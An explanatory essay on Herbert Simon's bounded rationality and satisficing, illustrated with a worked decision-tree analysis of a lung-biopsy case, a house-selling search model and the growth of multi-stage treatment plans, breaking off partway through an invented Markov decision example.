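# Herbert Simon's bounded rationality and multi-step clinical decisions

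## How the best treatment strategy is calculated

Bounded rationality is rational behaviour within the limits of what a person knows and can compute. The American social scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) introduced the term as a challenge to the standard economic theory of choice, in which a rational person compares every option by its consequences and chooses the best. Simon thought nobody could do the computing this theory requires, except for very simple problems.

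Medical treatment in stages is a practical test of the disagreement. A doctor orders a test, reads the result, starts a drug, watches the response and decides again, and the right first step depends on what the doctor will do later. Whether a clinician can work out the best plan depends partly on how much calculation it requires, which the case of one real patient is enough to show.

*Critical Decisions under Uncertainty* (Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer, 1988) uses a case from the records of the New England Medical Center. The patient, a 63-year-old man, had weak immune defences and preleukemia, a blood disorder that develops into leukemia. During the previous year he had developed a fungal sinus infection. The drug amphotericin B controlled it but mildly damaged his kidneys. Now he had a fever and pneumonia in both lungs. His doctors gave him antibiotics against every likely cause except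 fungi, partly to spare him more amphotericin. Three days later he was no better, and the laboratory cultures had grown nothing that could explain the pneumonia.

The doctors could give amphotericin at once on suspicion of a fungal infection, biopsy the lung first and give the drug only if the sample contained fungus, or carry on as before. For the biopsy, a surgeon could open the chest under general anaesthesia and remove a piece of lung (an open biopsy), or a doctor could pass a tube down the airway and remove a fragment (a bronchoscopic biopsy). A bronchoscopic biopsy is much safer but misses more infections.

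### The tree and its inputs

A decision tree is a diagram of choices, chance events and outcomes in the order in which they occur. By convention a square marks a point where the doctor chooses and a circle marks a point where chance decides. Albert (1978), in *Decision Theory in Medicine*, finds trees convenient for problems in which one decision depends on how an earlier one turned out. The tree for this patient starts at a square, and its branches run as follows:

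- Amphotericin now: the pneumonia is fungal or it is not, and he gets the drug either way.
- Open biopsy: he survives the operation or dies. If he survives, the pneumonia is fungal or not, and the biopsy shows fungus or does not. He gets amphotericin if it does, and otherwise goes without.
- Bronchoscopic biopsy: he survives the procedure or dies. If he survives, the doctor obtains lung tissue or fails to. With tissue, the branches continue as they do after an open biopsy. Without tissue, he goes on to an open biopsy, with some time lost.
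- No change: the pneumonia is fungal or not, and he gets no amphotericin.

Every path ends in an outcome, which needs a utility, a number for how good it is on a scale fixed for that decision. Kuipers and colleagues used the patient's percentage chance of surviving the illness, with 0 for death. They took their inputs from the medical literature where possible and otherwise from infectious disease consultants.

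| Input | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Probability that the pneumonia is fungal | 20% |
| Survival, fungal pneumonia with amphotericin | 44% |
| Survival, fungal pneumonia without amphotericin | 0% |
| Survival, nonfungal pneumonia | 60% |
| Survival lost if he gets amphotericin without needing it | 2 points |
| Survival lost if treatment of a fungal pneumonia comes late | 4 points |
| Death from open biopsy | 1.5% |
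| Death from bronchoscopic biopsy | 0.2% |
| Chance that bronchoscopic biopsy obtains tissue | 93.5% |
| Chance that open biopsy reveals a fungus that is present | 95% |
| Chance that bronchoscopic tissue reveals a fungus that is present | 71.5% |
| Chance that either biopsy is negative when there is no fungus | 99% |

The 20% in the top row is the least reliable of these numbers. It comes from studies of all pneumonia patients with weak immune defences, but this man had already not responded to three days of antibiotics aimed at nearly every other cause. This makes a fungus more likely, and the doctors who treated him put the chance at 30 to 35%. Kuipers and colleagues started with 20% and then varied it.

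### Folding back

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Analysts calculate it in a decision tree by folding back. They start at the last outcomes and work towards the first choice, taking the weighted average at each circle and choosing the branch with the highest expected utility at each square.

Two of the options need only one average. If the doctors change nothing, the man dies if the pneumonia is fungal and has a 60% chance if it is not:

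0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 60 = 48

If they give amphotericin now, he has a 44% chance with a fungal pneumonia and, because of the drug's toxicity, 58% rather than 60% without one:

0.20 × 44 + 0.80 × 58 = 55.2

Open biopsy takes more work. Suppose first that there is a fungus. The biopsy reveals it 95% of the time and he gets the drug; otherwise he dies of an infection that nobody treats. That gives 0.95 × 44 = 41.8. Now suppose there is none. The biopsy is correctly negative 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% he gets a drug he does not need, which gives 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 58 = 59.98. One step back towards the root, the two cases combine:

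0.20 × 41.8 + 0.80 × 59.98 = 56.34

And before any of this he has to survive the operation:

0.985 × 56.34 = 55.5

The bronchoscopic branch has the same shape with one extra fork. With tissue in hand, a fungal pneumonia is worth 0.715 × 44 = 31.46 and a nonfungal one 59.98 as before, so the average is 54.28. Without tissue he goes on to open biopsy. By then a fungal infection has had time to advance, and treatment saves 40% instead of 44%:

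0.985 × (0.20 × 0.95 × 40 + 0.80 × 59.98) = 54.75

Weighting the two by the chance of getting tissue, and then by the chance of surviving the bronchoscopy, gives:

0.998 × (0.935 × 54.28 + 0.065 × 54.75) = 54.2

Kuipers and colleagues report figures of 55.5% for open biopsy, 55.2% for immediate amphotericin, 54.2% for bronchoscopic biopsy and 48% for no change. The top two options differ by three patients in a thousand, and Kuipers and colleagues note that some analysts would call such a decision a toss-up.

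Those three patients are the net result of one gain and two losses. Compared with immediate treatment, open biopsy gains 1.58 points of survival by sparing most patients without a fungal infection a toxic drug. It loses 0.85 points to deaths from the operation and 0.44 to infections that the biopsy misses. A doctor who weighs only the danger of the drug against the danger of the operation will think that biopsy is clearly better, but the missed infections, which come later in the decision tree, remove more than half of that lead.

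### What comes after the result

Each of the four figures belongs to a strategy, a complete plan for what to do now and after every possible result. "Open biopsy" is shorthand for "open the chest, give amphotericin if the biopsy shows fungus, and withhold it if not". Kuipers and colleagues fixed the response to the biopsy result in advance. Strictly, though, what to do after a result is also a choice, and folding back should take the best branch there too.

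After a negative open biopsy the fixed rule is right, since the chance of a fungal infection has dropped to about 1%. A negative bronchoscopic biopsy is much less reassuring. If the doctor has obtained tissue from 1,000 such patients, 200 of them have a fungal pneumonia. The test misses 57 of those 200 and correctly clears 792 of the other 800. Of the 849 patients with a negative result, 57, or 6.7%, therefore have a fungal infection.

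On the published inputs, a patient in that group has a 56.0% chance of survival if the doctor withholds amphotericin, 57.1% if the doctor gives it anyway, and 57.6% if he goes on to an open biopsy, even after the penalty for delay. So the rule in the published tree is the worst of the three here. If the doctors start with bronchoscopy and move to open biopsy whenever the tissue shows no fungus, the whole strategy comes to 55.5%, level with going straight to open biopsy. (This assumes that an open biopsy is as good as ever at finding a fungus that the bronchoscope has just missed, which is probably generous.)

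The published tree does not include that plan, and adding it makes little practical difference to a choice that was already close. Still, it shows why a doctor can't judge the steps of a sequence one at a time. Bronchoscopy looked like the weakest of the three active options, but it is as good as the best one if the doctor does something different after a negative result.

### Changing the inputs

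An analyst who is unsure of an input can use sensitivity analysis, which means changing the input and checking whether the recommended option changes. In the simple form Albert describes, the analyst runs the calculation at both ends of the input's plausible range. If the same option is best at both ends, the exact value doesn't matter.

Here the obvious input to vary is the probability of a fungal infection; call it p. Immediate treatment then has an expected survival of

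44p + 58(1 − p) = 58 − 14p

and open biopsy has

0.985 × [41.8p + 59.98(1 − p)] = 0.985 × (59.98 − 18.18p)

Both fall as p rises, because fungal pneumonia is the deadlier kind. Open biopsy starts higher and falls faster, because the biopsy might miss each additional fungal case. Setting the two equal gives 1.08 = 3.91p, so the lines cross near p = 0.28.

Kuipers and colleagues write that immediate treatment is best once p exceeds 0.21, but their published inputs give a threshold of 0.28. Either the model they ran differed slightly from the table they printed, or 0.21 is a mistake. An operative mortality just under 2%, instead of 1.5%, would be enough to lower the threshold to 0.21.

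For this patient the discrepancy turns out not to matter. His own doctors' estimate of 30 to 35% lies above both figures, so on either one immediate amphotericin is narrowly the best option. Expected survival for the four published strategies, in percent, changes with p like this:

| Probability of fungus | No change | Bronchoscopic biopsy | Open biopsy | Amphotericin now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
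| 5% | 57.0 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| 10% | 54.0 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 56.6 |
| 20% | 48.0 | 54.2 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| 30% | 42.0 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 35% | 39.0 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.1 |

Which of the four strategies is best depends on the chance of a fungal infection. Changing nothing is best below about 0.6%, bronchoscopic biopsy from there to about 7%, open biopsy from 7% to 28%, and immediate treatment above 28%. The longer plan, with an open biopsy after a negative bronchoscopy, is almost equal to immediate treatment when the chance is 30%, but worse when it is 35%.

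The result is just as sensitive to other inputs. With p back at 20%, immediate treatment becomes better than open biopsy if the operation kills slightly more than 2% of patients, if it detects fewer than about 92% of fungal infections, or if unneeded amphotericin lowers survival by less than 1.6 points. Nobody could know these quantities that precisely for one very sick man. Kuipers and colleagues ran their own sensitivity analyses, which also suggested that the choice was close.

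The analysis is still useful because it rules out carrying on as before, which lowers survival by more than 7 points at p = 20% and 14 at 35%. An error in p matters little between 20% and 35%, because choosing the wrong one of the top two options lowers survival by at most 0.3 points.

The patient also has more at stake than survival. Amphotericin meant six to eight weeks in hospital, and an open biopsy meant chest surgery. Kuipers and colleagues thought that counting such burdens might shrink the differences further. Because the differences are already so small, a patient's particular dread of one of these burdens could also change the decision, so a fuller analysis would use his own utilities.

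### Why take the highest average

The utilities in this tree are chances of survival, so the option with the highest expected utility is the one most likely to keep the man alive, and the rule of maximising expected utility hardly needs a defence. Casali, Licitra and colleagues (2026), in *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*, likewise note that if cure from cancer is scored as 1 and every other outcome as 0, expected utility is the probability of cure. The rule becomes a substantive claim once there are intermediate outcomes, such as survival with failed kidneys.

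One defence of always choosing the option with the highest expected utility is that it works best in the long run. Over many similar and independent decisions, the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected utility, so someone who chooses this way will almost certainly do best overall. That might satisfy a hospital, but it is less persuasive for a patient who faces the decision once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also points out, with a medical example, that successive treatments are not independent, unlike spins of a roulette wheel. A patient who is still sick after one course of antibiotics is more likely to be sick after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread.

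The other defence starts from preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences among gambles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, lists four:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
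- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of some third thing instead.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem also explains why utilities have to be more than a ranking. Raising the utility of surviving with unneeded amphotericin from 58 to 59 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, but it raises the expected utility of immediate treatment to 56.0, above that of open biopsy.

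For decisions made in stages, the same entry gives an additional argument, which it credits to a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond. People who depart from expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or judge their options by something other than consequences. An inconsistent planner might decide today to withhold the drug after a negative biopsy, then want to give it when the negative result arrives, despite having learned nothing that the plan hadn't allowed for. Folding back avoids this because the analyst settles each later choice as it will look to the doctor at that point.

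According to the review *Rational decision making in medicine*, expected utility theory is the only known theory of choice that meets every mathematical axiom of rationality, but critics dispute whether rationality requires those axioms. The 2022 entry describes four challenges to the theory, from infinite values, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. At least two of them apply to the biopsy case. "Somewhere between 20 and 35%" is an imprecise probability, and a patient may be unable to weigh his kidneys against his chance of survival. Even so, the entry calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and clinical decision analysis takes it as the standard.

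### How decision analysis entered medicine

The theory reached medicine fifteen years after von Neumann and Morgenstern. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) proposed that doctors could reason with symbolic logic, probability and a theory of value. Doctors would first use logic to list the diagnoses that fit the findings, then use probability to rank them, and finally choose the action with the highest expected utility. The method did not deal with sequences. Fieschi and Gouvernet, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, consider its most important limitation to be that it takes in all the patient's symptoms at once and leaves out how a doctor collects them. They attribute this partly to the computers of the time, which ran jobs in batches and could not work through a case step by step with a doctor.

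In *Decision analysis and clinical judgment*, Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973) applied decision analysis to complex clinical problems. They used the example of a patient with severe hypertension and a possible narrowing of the artery to a kidney, and compared the doctor's options in both words and numbers. They also claimed that the formal strategies, qualitatively, closely resemble what expert clinicians already do informally but often cannot put into words. Jerome Kassirer co-wrote this paper and later co-wrote the biopsy study, in which the three lung specialists did not raise the option of immediate amphotericin until an interviewer asked about it.

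*Decision analysis* (1987), a progress report in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reports that computer programs had removed the burden of calculation, but that applications "have not been extensive". Health economists now use decision analysis widely to compare costs and benefits across populations, but according to Casali and colleagues, it has still not reached the bedside.

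## Simon's theory of bounded rationality

Expected utility theory assumes that a person could draw and solve something like the biopsy tree for any decision. In 1955, four years before Ledley and Lusted brought the theory into medicine, Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that it requires more than people can do. His subject was economics, and his examples are chess games and house sales. But he also wrote briefly about sequences of choices in which one step changes the value of the next, and those remarks apply directly to treatment in stages.

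The article does not use the two terms now associated with it, "satisficing" (searching until an option is good enough and then stopping) and "bounded rationality". *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the first term to a follow-up article of 1956, and *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) traces the second to a book of 1957.

### What global rationality requires

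Simon called the standard ideal "global" rationality. A globally rational person has a set of options, knows which outcomes may follow from each, and attaches a pay-off to every outcome (called a utility in the biopsy tree). To maximise expected utility, the person also needs a probability for every outcome of every option. The pay-offs must form a complete ordering, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition requires for gambles. Because the person has to specify the outcomes in advance, this ideal excludes what Simon called "unanticipated consequences".

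The max-min rule, one of the classical rules, does not require probabilities. Someone who follows it assumes that each option will turn out as badly as it can, and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule would not have helped the doctors in the biopsy case, because the worst outcome of every option was the patient's death.

Simon also distinguished the options open to a person from the options the person considers. The lung specialists who did not think to mention immediate amphotericin were choosing from fewer options than the decision tree included.

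Simon's central empirical claim is that there is "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform the required computations in choices of any complexity. In 1955 he had little support for this beyond introspection and everyday experience, and he conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision maker than the conscious mind.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon reviewed laboratory tests and concluded that most people follow expected utility theory when a gamble is simple and transparent enough, but that many or most of them depart from it at the smallest complication. In one experiment, people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Anyone who always guesses X will be right 70% of the time. Instead, people look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3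 × 0.3).

Some economists thought such evidence irrelevant. Milton Friedman had argued that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are good, so people need only behave as if they had done the calculation. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) replied that people do not behave that way. He cited experiments, including work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people sometimes ignored what they already knew and sometimes barely responded to new evidence.

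Artinger and colleagues report that people who can learn from experience come close to the best possible rule for when to stop searching. Simon's argument is therefore strongest for complicated choices that a person has had little chance to practise.

### Settling for good enough

Simon proposed several simplifications, but noted that people do not use all of them all the time. The most important is to sort pay-offs into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of measuring them finely. Someone selling a house might consider $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. Psychologists already called such a boundary the aspiration level.

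One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon answered that the seller may never have the two offers side by side, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In other cases, extra money above some point may add so little that two categories are a fair approximation.

Search takes much less effort when outcomes are classed only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The person first picks out some outcomes that would clearly be satisfactory, then looks for an option that seems to lead to them, and investigates the consequences of that option only. If the consequences are satisfactory, the person can stop searching, because no outcome is rated higher than "satisfactory" and more information could not improve the choice.

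Simon thought that chess players choose moves in this way, and he tried to measure how much work it saves them. Eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10^24 legal continuations, or roughly 30 possible moves per turn. He applied his own procedure to two positions and needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. This was a rough experiment, and he did not check whether the moves were any good. The saving also depends on the game, because the search ends early only if the player can recognise a fair share of the winning positions on sight. In 1976 Simon reported that later research on expert players agreed with his figure, as they seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move.

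The basic rule is awkward for medicine because it requires an option whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory. In the biopsy case, every option might end in death, so none would pass. The doctors could instead accept any plan that offers at least a 50% chance of survival, but then they would need probabilities again, along with most of the decision tree.

Another simplification deals with values that have no common measure. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige but have no rate for trading one against another. Simon suggested setting a separate minimum for each value, so that an option is satisfactory if it meets every minimum. A patient who cannot weigh preserving his kidneys against his chance of survival could set a minimum for each. The drawback is that a plan just below one minimum fails, however good it is otherwise.

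Rules like these may leave a person with several satisfactory options or with none. If there are several, the person takes the first one found, so the choice depends on the order of search. A house seller has no control over that order. A chess player decides what to look at first, but Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict that decision. This gap matters in a clinic because the patient may get the first acceptable treatment that comes to the doctor's mind.

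The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a person who finds nothing satisfactory can lower it until an option passes. The person can also keep the standard and look for more options, which Simon regarded as the more persistent response. He had seen this response when he gave students and friends a business problem in which one option promised either a large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent safer options.

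### When one choice changes the next

All this concerns single choices, or a series of choices linked only by a changing standard. Near the end of the article, Simon considered a stronger link, where the pay-off of one step depends on the steps before it. He wrote that a person would then have to choose a strategy for the whole sequence at the outset to optimise, and that the problem would quickly exceed the person's computing capacity. He did not say how many steps this would take. The biopsy tree is small enough to solve by hand, so it does not prove his claim, but decision trees for treatments with more stages grow very quickly.

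As a compromise, Simon suggested scoring each step by its immediate pay-off and the position it leaves the person in for later steps. A household does something like this when it counts both what it spends this year and what it has left in savings. A chess player can look ten moves ahead and judge the resulting position without playing the game out to the end.

In the biopsy case, bronchoscopy does very little immediate harm and usually gives a negative result. The value of that position depends on what the doctor does next. The best response is worth 1.6 points more than the worst, which is enough to move bronchoscopy from last among the active options to level with the first. A doctor who uses this shortcut can therefore skip the later decisions only by guessing what they are worth, and a modest error in that guess can change the first choice.

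Simon noted that to value a position precisely, the player would have to carry the strategy beyond the point where he had planned to stop. Errors in this valuation matter less if later pay-offs count for less than early ones, as they often do in economics. This helps little when treating a man with pneumonia, because the main pay-off comes at the end.

Simon mentioned two further complications without trying to formalise them. First, people's preferences may change with experience. For example, people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten some. Second, trying an option is one way to find out what it does, so part of the value of a step is what the person learns from it. A doctor, for instance, may start a drug partly to see whether the patient responds.

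### Selling a house

In an appendix, Simon solved one sequential problem exactly, that of a man selling his house. Each morning the man sets an acceptance price, and he takes the day's best offer if it is higher. Otherwise he keeps the house and tries again the next day. Simon proved that the best acceptance price for any day equals the sale price the man can expect if he does not sell that day and acts optimally from then on. If there is a last day on which he will take whatever he can get, he can find all the prices by working backwards from it, which is the same procedure as folding back a decision tree.

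Simon gave only the algebra, but a small example is easy to solve. Suppose three days are left and one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100 thousand dollars. A refused offer can't be accepted later.

On the last day the seller takes any offer, and the average offer is 50.

With two days left, he should refuse anything below 50, because waiting is worth 50. Half of all offers are above that, and those average 75. His expected price is therefore

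0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5

With three days left, waiting is worth 62.5, so that becomes his standard. He has a 37.5% chance of a better offer, and such offers average 81.25:

0.375 × 81.25 + 0.625 × 62.5 = 69.5

| Days left | Lowest offer to accept today | Expected price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | any | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 69.5 |

With ten days left he should hold out for 85, and he can expect about 86.

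Once the seller has these standards, he needs hardly any information, since he only has to compare each offer with a number. But to set them, Simon wrote, he needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on every later day. If he is wrong about those probabilities, he can do badly by following the exact solution. Suppose offers never exceed 60. With standards of 62.5 and then 50, he cannot sell on the first day and probably will not on the second, and his expected price is 34.2, compared with 41.7 for a seller who knew the true range.

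Simon's alternative is a seller with "a more bumbling kind of rationality". This seller assumes some price at which he can certainly sell by a given date. He starts with a high acceptance price, watches what people offer, and adjusts his price up or down until he gets an offer he will accept, all without calculating any probabilities.

Suppose Simon's seller asks for 80 on the first day and 60 on the second, then takes any offer on the third. If offers range from 0 to 100, his expected price is 67.6, less than two below the best possible and well above the 50 he would average by taking the first offer. If offers stop at 60, however, the same schedule gets him only 30 on average, less than the seller who calculated from the wrong range. The method depends on having time to watch the offers and respond to them, and used-car dealers have more than three days. Artinger and colleagues describe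 a study of online car sales in which nearly all dealers priced much as Simon's seller does. They started high, kept the price for a fixed period, and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors waited less time before each cut.

Both house sellers take the first offer that meets a standard, and both change the standard as time passes. One derives the standard from a full set of probabilities, while the other finds it by trial and error. Trial and error is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. A dealer who asks too much loses a few weeks, but a patient may not get another chance if the doctors aim too high or wait too long to change course.

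### Substantive and procedural rationality

By 1976 Simon had a more general way to express the disagreement. Behaviour is *substantively* rational when it suits a person's goals, given the circumstances, and *procedurally* rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. A doctor who gives the best drug on a careless hunch is only substantively rational. If the doctor instead thinks the case through sensibly but chooses a treatment slightly worse than the best, the decision is procedurally rational.

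Economists could concentrate on substantive rationality because the goal and the circumstances determined the right answer, so it didn't matter how anyone found it. Simon's example is the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. But some problems have a best answer that nobody can find with an acceptable amount of work. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities could in principle check every route, but 20 cities allow about 6 × 10^16 of them. Simon argued that in such cases a theory of rationality has to be about good procedures for finding good solutions.

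Simon saw two ways to handle a problem that is too large to solve. One is to simplify it until an exact solution becomes possible. He and his colleagues had done this for factories that must set production month by month, where each month's output affects the next through the leftover stock. They assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve. Real costs only approximate this, but the assumption lets a planner use the average sales forecast instead of the probability of every possible level of sales. They hoped that the best decision in the model would be a good decision in the factory. The other way is to keep the realistic detail and search for a satisfactory solution instead of the best one. In his Nobel lecture, Simon added that neither approach is better in general.

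Simon was inclined to count both exact solutions to simplified problems and good-enough solutions to more realistic ones as satisficing. On that view, the biopsy analysis is satisficing too, because Kuipers and colleagues left out some of the later choices and every burden except death, then solved the remaining problem exactly. Clinicians who choose between a decision tree and a rule of thumb are therefore choosing between two simplifications, and should compare how much each one harms the patient.

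If every workable procedure counts as satisficing, then we can predict very little from knowing that someone satisfices. Artinger and colleagues could not find this broad sense in Simon's early writings and think it arose later, when the term had come to stand for his whole critique. The narrow sense, in which a person searches until something meets an aspiration level, is more useful because researchers can check whether people do it.

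### Three later readings

Researchers have since developed bounded rationality in different directions, often under Simon's name. In *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2024) says that economists and psychologists "hijacked" the idea. Simon's texts give some support to this claim, but also to the people he accuses.

Many economists still assumed that people optimise, but included the costs of searching and calculating. In 1961 George Stigler described someone shopping for a used car who keeps looking as long as another search is worth more than it costs. Researchers who take a related approach, now often called resource rationality, ask what the best use of a limited mind would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* places work by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) in this line of research.

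The house-selling appendix is an optimising model of this kind, and Artinger and colleagues consider it the first model of search under known probabilities. In his Nobel lecture, Simon pointed out that he had anticipated Stigler, though he misremembered the house-selling example as part of the 1956 article. He also conceded that moving aspiration levels might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs.

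But Simon did not think people could do the optimising. In 1955 he wrote that a person does not generally know what it costs to find new options. In the lecture he added that theories like Stigler's make the task harder, because someone who could not solve the original problem must now also work out what a more accurate solution would be worth. A doctor unsure of the 20% chance of fungus would have to solve the decision tree to calculate whether a better estimate justifies the delay.

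I think this objection is decisive against a theory in which the decision maker does the sum.

It has less force against a scientist who works out from the outside which simple procedure would best serve a limited mind, and then checks whether people use it. Simon left room for such work. He wrote that to call one procedure more rational than another, we usually need a broader standard that covers both.

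**Heuristics and biases.** Kahneman and Tversky studied heuristics, simple rules for judging or choosing that ignore part of the information, and recorded where people's answers depart from probability theory and expected utility. Kahneman later described this work as a map of bounded rationality. According to Artinger and colleagues, he and Tversky did not connect it with Simon's work until 1981, and the two programmes interpret these departures differently. Kahneman and Tversky kept the classical theory as the standard and attributed departures to faults in people's judgement. Simon, who wrote in 1985 that "Bounded rationality is not irrationality," doubted that the standard applied.

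The contrast between Simon's view and that of Kahneman and Tversky is fair but easy to exaggerate. Kahneman and Tversky thought that heuristics were generally useful, and Simon called their results some of the most "dramatic and convincing" refutations of expected utility theory as a description of behaviour. Simon's early writing also attributes satisficing to a deficit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him on people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". But he did not accept that failing to maximise makes a person irrational when maximising is impossible.

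**Ecological rationality.** On this reading, a simple rule is rational if it suits the environment in which a person uses it. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Bounding rationality to the world*, present it as Simon's original conception, and it does take up a part of his theory that the other readings tend to neglect. The 1955 article promised a sequel on the environment. In that sequel, the 1956 article, a very simple organism keeps itself alive by satisficing, because its rule fits its surroundings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about bounded rationality. Simon also liked what he saw of the programme. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote his endorsement of a 1999 book on simple heuristics, which he said struck "a great blow for sanity". (It was a blurb,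 so some enthusiasm was to be expected.)

Supporters of the ecological reading go further than Simon did in two respects. They hold that a simple rule can match or beat a complex method, whereas Simon said only that people's approximations are workable, and warned that they may not be the best even for the computing power people have. They also distinguish sharply between problems with known options and probabilities, where optimising sets the standard, and uncertain or intractable problems, where simple rules can do better. Gigerenzer and Goldstein acknowledge that Simon might have disagreed with a similar distinction they draw, because in 1973 he denied that there was any real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. The ecological reading is closest to his interest in how people actually decide and in what settings. Whether simple rules do as well as calculation in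 medicine has to be settled by medical evidence rather than by Simon's authority.

### Acting within limits and extending them

Simon also separated two questions. The first is how a person should behave given the limits on what he knows and can compute. The second is how to extend those limits so that he can act more rationally by the standard of a more complete model. A doctor who has to make a decision this afternoon faces the first question, while someone who builds a decision tree, or a program to solve it, is working on the second.

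Chess showed that a computer can solve a problem by a method no person could use. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he expected it to win by using the heuristics of human experts. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, and according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, it won largely through speed of calculation.

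## How the calculation grows with each further stage

Simon wrote that planning a whole sequence of choices would quickly exceed a person's computing capacity, but he gave no figures. To work some out for a simple case, suppose a doctor has three possible actions at each stage of treatment, and each action can have three results.

With one stage there are three strategies, one per action. With two stages, a strategy consists of a first action, plus a second action for each of the three results that might follow. That makes four choices with three options each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 strategies. A third stage adds nine more choices, one for each pair of results.

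| Stages | Choices in one strategy | Possible strategies | Decision points in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 1,594,323 | 91 |
| 4 | 40 | about 1.2 × 10^19 | 820 |
| 10 | 29,524 | a number with 14,087 digits | 435,848,050 |

A doctor who assessed one strategy per second without stopping would need 18 days to finish the three-stage list and 385 billion years to finish the four-stage list.

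Many of these strategies would be absurd, such as repeating a drug that has just caused a severe allergic reaction. A doctor would reject them immediately, but has to do so by judgement, before calculating anything, and may reject a good strategy too.

Folding back makes the list unnecessary. The best action at any point in the tree depends only on what can happen from there on, so an analyst can settle each decision point once and carry a single number backwards. The last column of the table counts these points. Each stage has nine times as many as the one before, because three actions with three results each lead to nine new points, and four stages have 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820. (One strategy contains only 40 choices because a doctor who follows it never reaches the points that lie beyond the rejected actions.)

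Every decision point needs three weighted averages, one per action. The biopsy tree took about ten averages. Four full stages take 2,460, or 41 hours of work at one per minute. Ten stages take 1.3 billion, which is impossible for a person but takes a computer only seconds. Twenty stages have 1.5 × 10^18 decision points, and a computer evaluating a billion of them per second would need 48 years.

Obtaining the inputs is a bigger obstacle than doing the arithmetic. Each of those 1.3 billion averages could require its own set of probabilities, and no medical study could supply them.

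### Replacing histories with states

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choices in which the present state carries all that matters for the future. The decision points in a tree stand for histories, meaning everything the doctor has done and seen so far. If two histories leave the patient in the same condition, the model treats them as one. Denton (2018), in *Optimization of Sequential Decision Making for Chronic Diseases*, describes the main parts:

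- States: the conditions a patient can be in, such as mild or severe disease.
- Actions: what the doctor can do in each state.
- Transition probabilities: the chance of moving from one state to each of the others by the next decision, given the action.
- Rewards: the value of each period, given the state and the action. In medicine this is often a quality-adjusted life year, a year of life marked down for illness and side effects.

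The best strategy comes from the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write V(s, t) for the expected total reward from time t onwards for a patient in state s whose doctor always chooses well. Then

V(s, t) = the largest, over all actions a, of: r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, t + 1)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the coming period, and the sum runs over every state s′ the patient might move to, each weighted by its probability. Solving the equation also means folding back, but each state needs only one calculation per stage, however many histories lead to it.

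If only the latest result matters for the future in the simple case above, ten stages have 28 decision points instead of 436 million: one at the start and three at each later stage, one for each possible result.

### A two-year example

The following disease and its numbers are invented. A patient has severe disease, and a doctor will choose between two drugs today and again in a year. The relief drug eases symptoms but does little to the disease. The slow drug has unpleasant side effects but makes the disease more likely to be mild next year.

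| State | Drug | Reward this year | Chance of mild disease next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | Relief | 50 | 10% |
| Severe | Slow | 30 | 50% |
| Mild | Relief | 90 | 50% |
| Mild | Slow | 80 | 90% |

A patient who ends the second year with mild disease gets a further 40 points to represent the later years, while one who ends it with severe disease gets none.

Start with the second year. If the disease is severe, the two drugs are worth

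relief: 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 54

slow: 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50

and if it is mild,

relief: 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 110

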